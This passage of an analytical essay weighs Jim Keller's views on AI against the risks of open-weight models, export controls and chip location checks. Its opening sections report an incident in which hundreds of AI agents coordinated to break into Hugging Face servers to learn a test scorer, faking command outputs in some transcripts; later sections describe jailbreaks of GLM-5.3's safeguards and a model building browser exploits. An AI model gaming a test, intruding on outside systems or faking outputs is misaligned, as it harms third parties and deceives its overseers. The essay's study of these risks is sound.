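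Redwood Research counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining was to learn how the scorer worked.

Nothing in this account suggests that a person directed the attack, so the incident counts against a neat division between dangerous people and harmless machines. People still played a large part by choosing a hacking test and leaving a route between the sandboxes. Many of the tasks were also unfair. The investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, according to LessWrong readers' comments on the report.

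The case against Keller's argument about separate interests is stronger. The agents had no evident dispute with Hugging Face and attacked it because its servers might hold something useful for passing a test, much as the builder digs where the ants happen to live. Their narrow, mundane goal still brought them into conflict with outsiders.

But the agents did not behave much like the machines in Pageau's films. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others, which would be unexpected from anything with a survival instinct. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they faked command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. One computer intrusion also does not show that AI is more dangerous than people, who have fought world wars. Keller does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident.

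The investigation also covered little outside 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's terms excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security breach. The investigators could not query the internal OpenAI model behind most of the activity. According to OpenAI, agents in training were already using such boards in May, and its own systems remained compromised after 13 July, so the published account covers only part of what happened. One of the investigators writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack is a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

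### Whether society can adjust in time

Keller's most general reason for optimism is that societies regulate themselves after a disruption. Besides the nuclear standoff, he gave the example of American suburbs. After the Second World War, builders put up houses with yards for millions of families, and Keller grew up in a "suburban dystopia", cut off from community life. Planners later built towns around places where people could meet, and some suburbs improved, though not all.

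Peterson pointed out that people had had twenty years to solve that problem. Keller had already said that the next twenty years' worth of progress would probably take five to ten years. At that speed, a society that took twenty years to correct one mistake would go through what used to be forty to eighty years of change in the meantime. Self-regulation may still work, but its slow success with housing is weak evidence that it will work quickly with AI. The nuclear example is also weak evidence, because if deterrence had failed, there might have been nobody left to discuss it.

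Keller also expected people to regulate their own use of AI. He predicted that in five or ten years most people's best friends would be AIs. Pageau compared such a friend to a genie that grants wishes people do not fully understand. Keller thought a friend who always agreed with you would "probably" become boring. Yet he accepted that advertising-funded platforms profit by competing for attention, and people have not left those platforms out of boredom.

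Keller was willing to consider legal limits on the platforms. He said society could decide that it did not want advertising money to drive them, and that this would probably be "a smart decision". He observed that a hammer does not fight its owner for attention. He also thought the public should discuss Apple's control of its App Store, where it takes 30%, as was already happening in Europe.

He had told Fridman that, while working on Tesla's self-driving computer, he worried that the rules would prescribe a particular technology, as brake rules written around hydraulic systems do. He was relieved to find regulators more interested in outcomes, such as whether a car hits pedestrians or runs a red light. He also thought it right for the public to scrutinise accidents involving self-driving cars and to expect the cars to be safer than human drivers. Rules based on outcomes would also suit AI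 agents quite well, because a rule against breaking into other people's computers need not mention how a model works. Keller did say that nobody succeeds by stopping change, but as far as can be established, he has not said publicly whether governments should license the training of advanced models or restrict their release.

### Many AI systems or a few

Keller connects AI risk to openness by asking who will control the technology. He told Peterson and Pageau that AI would not be "winner-take-all", because many people were working on it in many places and its cost would fall quickly. He compared it to the personal computer. Early computers belonged to large organisations, but PCs put ordinary people online, where someone could post a government document and 100,000 others could read it. Keller expected people to have their own AI systems that would remove advertisements, compare fifteen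 versions of a news story and point out how each was manipulating them. He thought it would be hard for a large platform to fake a story that a billion people could check.

Pageau objected that every gain in power strengthens central control as well as access. He said a search company can steer what people see, and a censor can change an online record with a click instead of cutting up old newspapers, as in *1984*. Keller replied that the information is also "on a billion hard drives", so erasing one copy would leave a thousand others. He conceded that history had gone "both directions". He said Amazon gave small businesses access to customers everywhere and then began to control the flow of information to them. Microsoft let anyone write and sell a cheap program, and later became what he called a difficult company.

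By the end of the conversation, Keller was describing a distributed future as something people were "working really hard" to bring about, which is more defensible than predicting that it will simply happen. Tenstorrent's unsigned "An open future" later warned similarly about a few companies owning AI.

Falling costs alone may not keep power from concentrating. Keller said that a supercomputer's price drops from millions of dollars to $10 in about thirty years. Starting from $1 million, the price would halve roughly every 22 months. At that rate, the 16 Galaxy servers that run DeepSeek quickly for 32 users would cost as much as Tenstorrent's $9,999 workstation in thirteen or fourteen years. An individual could then afford them, but the largest companies would have benefited from the same price drops and could have bought far more computing.

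Personal AI systems would also need to be independent of one another to work as a check. If fifteen systems each misjudge a news story one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. If all fifteen run the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single system. A billion people's personal assistants, if built on three or four companies' models, could be much closer to the second case.

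The Hugging Face agents give some reason for concern here. There were many of them, but one internal model accounted for most of the activity, and they cooperated far more than they restrained one another. However, one agent recognised "malicious activity" and stayed out, and the agent that found the credentials vetoed a plan to deceive people into giving access. The incident is not a fair test of the diverse society of AIs that Keller has in mind, since the agents were largely copies of one model with the same kind of task, but it does show that having many agents does not guarantee diversity.

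Keller cited OpenAI as one sign that AI was already spreading widely, saying it would "open source a lot of it". That remark is now dated, and it was generous even in 2022, when OpenAI had released its Whisper speech model but kept GPT-3's parameters private. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, but outsiders could not examine the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Because only OpenAI controlled that model, the investigators depended on its permission, but OpenAI could also deactivate the model and lock it away, which no developer can do once thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

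## Open-weight models: the safety objections and where the sides part

Keller does not appear to have taken a public position on whether developers should release the weights of powerful models, or on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. His closest remarks are about the technology that models run on. At a technology fair in Dubai, he told the Anadolu news agency that Tenstorrent had developed open-source processor technology and opened its AI compiler, The Express Tribune reported. He also said of current models that "we haven't got close to the limit". If he is right, the open-weight models of the next few years will be able to do more good and more harm than today's. The debate over releasing them matters to his case because Tenstorrent's "An open future" calls for the whole stack to be open, and the model is one layer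 of that stack.

SB 1047 was an early test of that argument. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the bill covered the largest models and their derivatives, and required precautions against harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But a developer has little control over what others make from a model they have downloaded. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that the bill could discourage releases of large open-weight models, which would be justified only if such models threatened human survival. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, two months after the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks. Both decisions came well before open-weight models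 could break into a web browser.

### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer loses these options permanently when it releases the weights. People can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They find misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

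GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, is a concrete example of the objection. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried it. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only if whoever runs a copy of the model chooses to use them. The refusal training is part of the weights, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse such training easily.

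Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the comparison. But AISI, which has no product to sell, also found that the safeguards on the earlier open-weight models it tested barely hindered its work.

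### What everyone else gains

AISI also describes the benefits of open weights. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for the computing. The developer cannot change or retire the copy, so a hospital could test one version thoroughly and keep using it for years. Some safety research also requires the weights, because scientists studying how a model reaches its answers need to examine its internal workings. AISI's Model Transparency team depends on this access for part of its work. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no such access to OpenAI's internal model. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also recognise significant advantages for research and industry.

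Z.ai argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, which should not be left under the control of a few closed-model companies. Fasano and colleagues concede that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Nvidia, which Keller accuses of closed computing, is a prominent supporter of open models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Chinese open models in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), saying that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. Huang benefits when more people run models, because many will use Nvidia's chips.

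### Marginal risk in software security

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and closed models already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A dangerous model may still have a low marginal risk if criminals already have something as good. This is partly the case in software security, where researchers can find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But a model that also builds attacks could let many more people carry them out.

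In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public fixes to attack the Firefox browser. When Firefox's makers fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

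Such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a closed model, so a price of $1,000 is a significant change. But that price excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment that a criminal might not need. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it.

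The experiment also does not isolate the effect of releasing the weights. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through online providers, including Z.ai itself, and no provider stopped the work. A closed model with equally weak checks would have given the same result. But its owner could tighten those checks the next day, while anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 can run it without the providers' checks. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this ability to run a model privately is the main change for criminals, because an AI agent could help at many stages of a break-in.

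Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is less worried. Early in October 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had restricted in April, had leaked as an open-weight model. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and accepted that "fine" was too mild a word for a period of expensive repairs. Lambert points out that the Firefox attack still requires someone to plant the malicious page and lure people to it, and expects attacks to accelerate without a sudden jump in danger. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

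Judging each release by its marginal risk can let the total risk grow through many small increases. Once GLM-5.3 is public, a slightly better model adds only a little to what attackers can do, and the same will be true of the model after that. If each of ten releases raised the expected harm by 5% over the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet the total would rise by 63%. A government that wanted to limit the total would have to set a fixed level of acceptable harm as well as compare each model with the last. Developers currently have no shared standard for when to release an advanced model.

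### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare for each new ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay with an index that combines many tests of general ability. It finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score and counts the days since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

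*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index of hacking and security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4, a closed model from March that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, which scored 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch counted the 6-7 months back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August, so the lag at release was closer to five months.

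AISI had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the model matched closed models that were four months older. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on. The measured gap in general ability also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a wider gap where the questions were private, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

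| Source | Ability tested | Lag | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | Release of the open-weight model |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months | Date of the study |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months | Date of the study |

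The lag in cybersecurity may already be shorter than Epoch's figure, since Ament and colleagues cite early results suggesting that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at it than GLM-5.3. But Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models long before they release one, which would make the lag behind their best internal models longer.

Anthropic used the delay to give Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fixing that many in five months would mean about 65 a day, and users aren't protected until they install the fixes. The Firefox experiment shows that attackers can learn where to look from a published fix. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix becomes public just after one update and an attacker needs two days to exploit the vulnerability, users may be exposed for five days. Faster updates would help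 defenders even if the lag between models stayed the same. The lag is much less useful to the small security teams that Z.ai mentions if they have no access to the closed models in the meantime.

### Open tools and open weights

Most of what Keller's company has released consists of compilers, kernels and libraries, which carry a different risk from weights. A compiler contains no knowledge of hacking or biology for anyone to unlock, so it could add to misuse mainly by making a dangerous model cheaper or easier to run or alter. Publishing a compiler is just as irreversible as publishing weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

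AISI's network test used 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. The price differed almost fortyfold between the two open-weight models, while kernels that doubled a chip's speed would roughly halve the cost of a run. In the Firefox case, halving the cost would save an attacker about $500 per version, and one working attack can be used on every visitor who has that version. The savings would matter more to a gang that kept hundreds of agents running against different networks.

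GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a single Tenstorrent Galaxy server could hold it. But such models also run on Nvidia's chips, so closed low-level software has not kept anyone from using them. Tenstorrent's code therefore gives people another supplier, and perhaps a lower price, for something they can already do. A fair test would compare the cost of running the same model on the same chip with open and with closed software. Investigators would also need to learn from real attacks whether the price of computing had held anyone back. If it had not, there would be little safety reason to keep compilers closed.

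### Concentrated control or widespread misuse

Keller worries more about people with unchecked power than about AI, but that worry could support either side of the debate over open weights, because a criminal gains power by downloading a model and a company gains power if it alone decides who may use the best one.

Open-weight models seem to limit the second kind of power. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* combined several benchmarks and set the best result of each period at 100. Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek V3 later reached 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. A customer who can switch to a nearly equal model is harder to overcharge or cut off. But downloading weights does not give anyone the chips to run them at scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity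 since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The supply of new open-weight models also depends on the few companies that can afford to train them, any of which could stop releasing them.

The evidence of misuse is more immediate but hard to interpret. The disclosures of Black October may mean that attackers have become more dangerous, or that defenders are finding flaws first. Lambert says people who fear open weights have made a falsifiable prediction that current models will cripple computer systems on a scale not seen before. To check it properly, investigators would have to record which model each attacker used, which is difficult with open weights because a privately run copy leaves no records with a provider. To judge the risk of concentrated control, it would be useful to see how companies with closed models treat customers where no open-weight model comes close,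 for example whether they raise prices or withdraw services that people depend on.

Even with good figures, people would still have to judge how to weigh a theft against a loss of independence. The answer may also differ from one skill to another. A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, which leaves less for anyone to unlock later. That could work for some knowledge about biological weapons, which few users need. It works poorly for cybersecurity, because Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws and defenders want that skill.

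### Chips as a point of control

Some policies try to control AI through its hardware. Export controls, for example, limit which countries can buy advanced chips. They are easier to enforce when a few companies sell nearly all of those chips, but Keller wants more suppliers. Tenstorrent also licenses its designs to other chipmakers, according to Move the Needle's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia's AI computing* (2026), and each licensee is another company for officials to watch. Export controls could still cover these chips, because US rules have set limits by computing performance instead of by brand, and few factories can make the most advanced chips. RISC-V is harder to withhold because its specification is already public.

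China's small share of computing capacity is consistent with the controls having worked but does not prove that they did. Limits on chips did not stop a Chinese company from developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only about three months behind the best closed models, although the company might have come closer without them. The limits do even less to stop people elsewhere from using the model once its weights are public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Officials would need sales figures by company and destination, and evidence of what buyers did after failing to get Nvidia's chips, to find out whether new suppliers weaken the controls.

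Proposed location checks would help detect smuggling. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a signature made from a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A late reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be slow.

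Public compilers and kernels should not affect such a check if the key and the signing code are in a protected part of the chip. The Open Chiplet Atlas Harness Tenstorrent released includes a security processor that might be suitable for holding both. An owner with the source code could remove the check from an ordinary driver, and a determined owner could probably alter a closed driver too.

Licensed designs are a bigger problem for location checks than open software is. In Tenstorrent's *Jim Keller talks AI Hardware on PCIe Cards*, Keller said he did not want to "ask somebody for permission" to change how a processor works. A licensee with the same freedom could leave the location check out of its own chip, unless the law or its contract required one. The effect of open software is easier to test, because independent engineers could take a chip with a built-in check, change any of the public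 code and try to make the chip report a false location.
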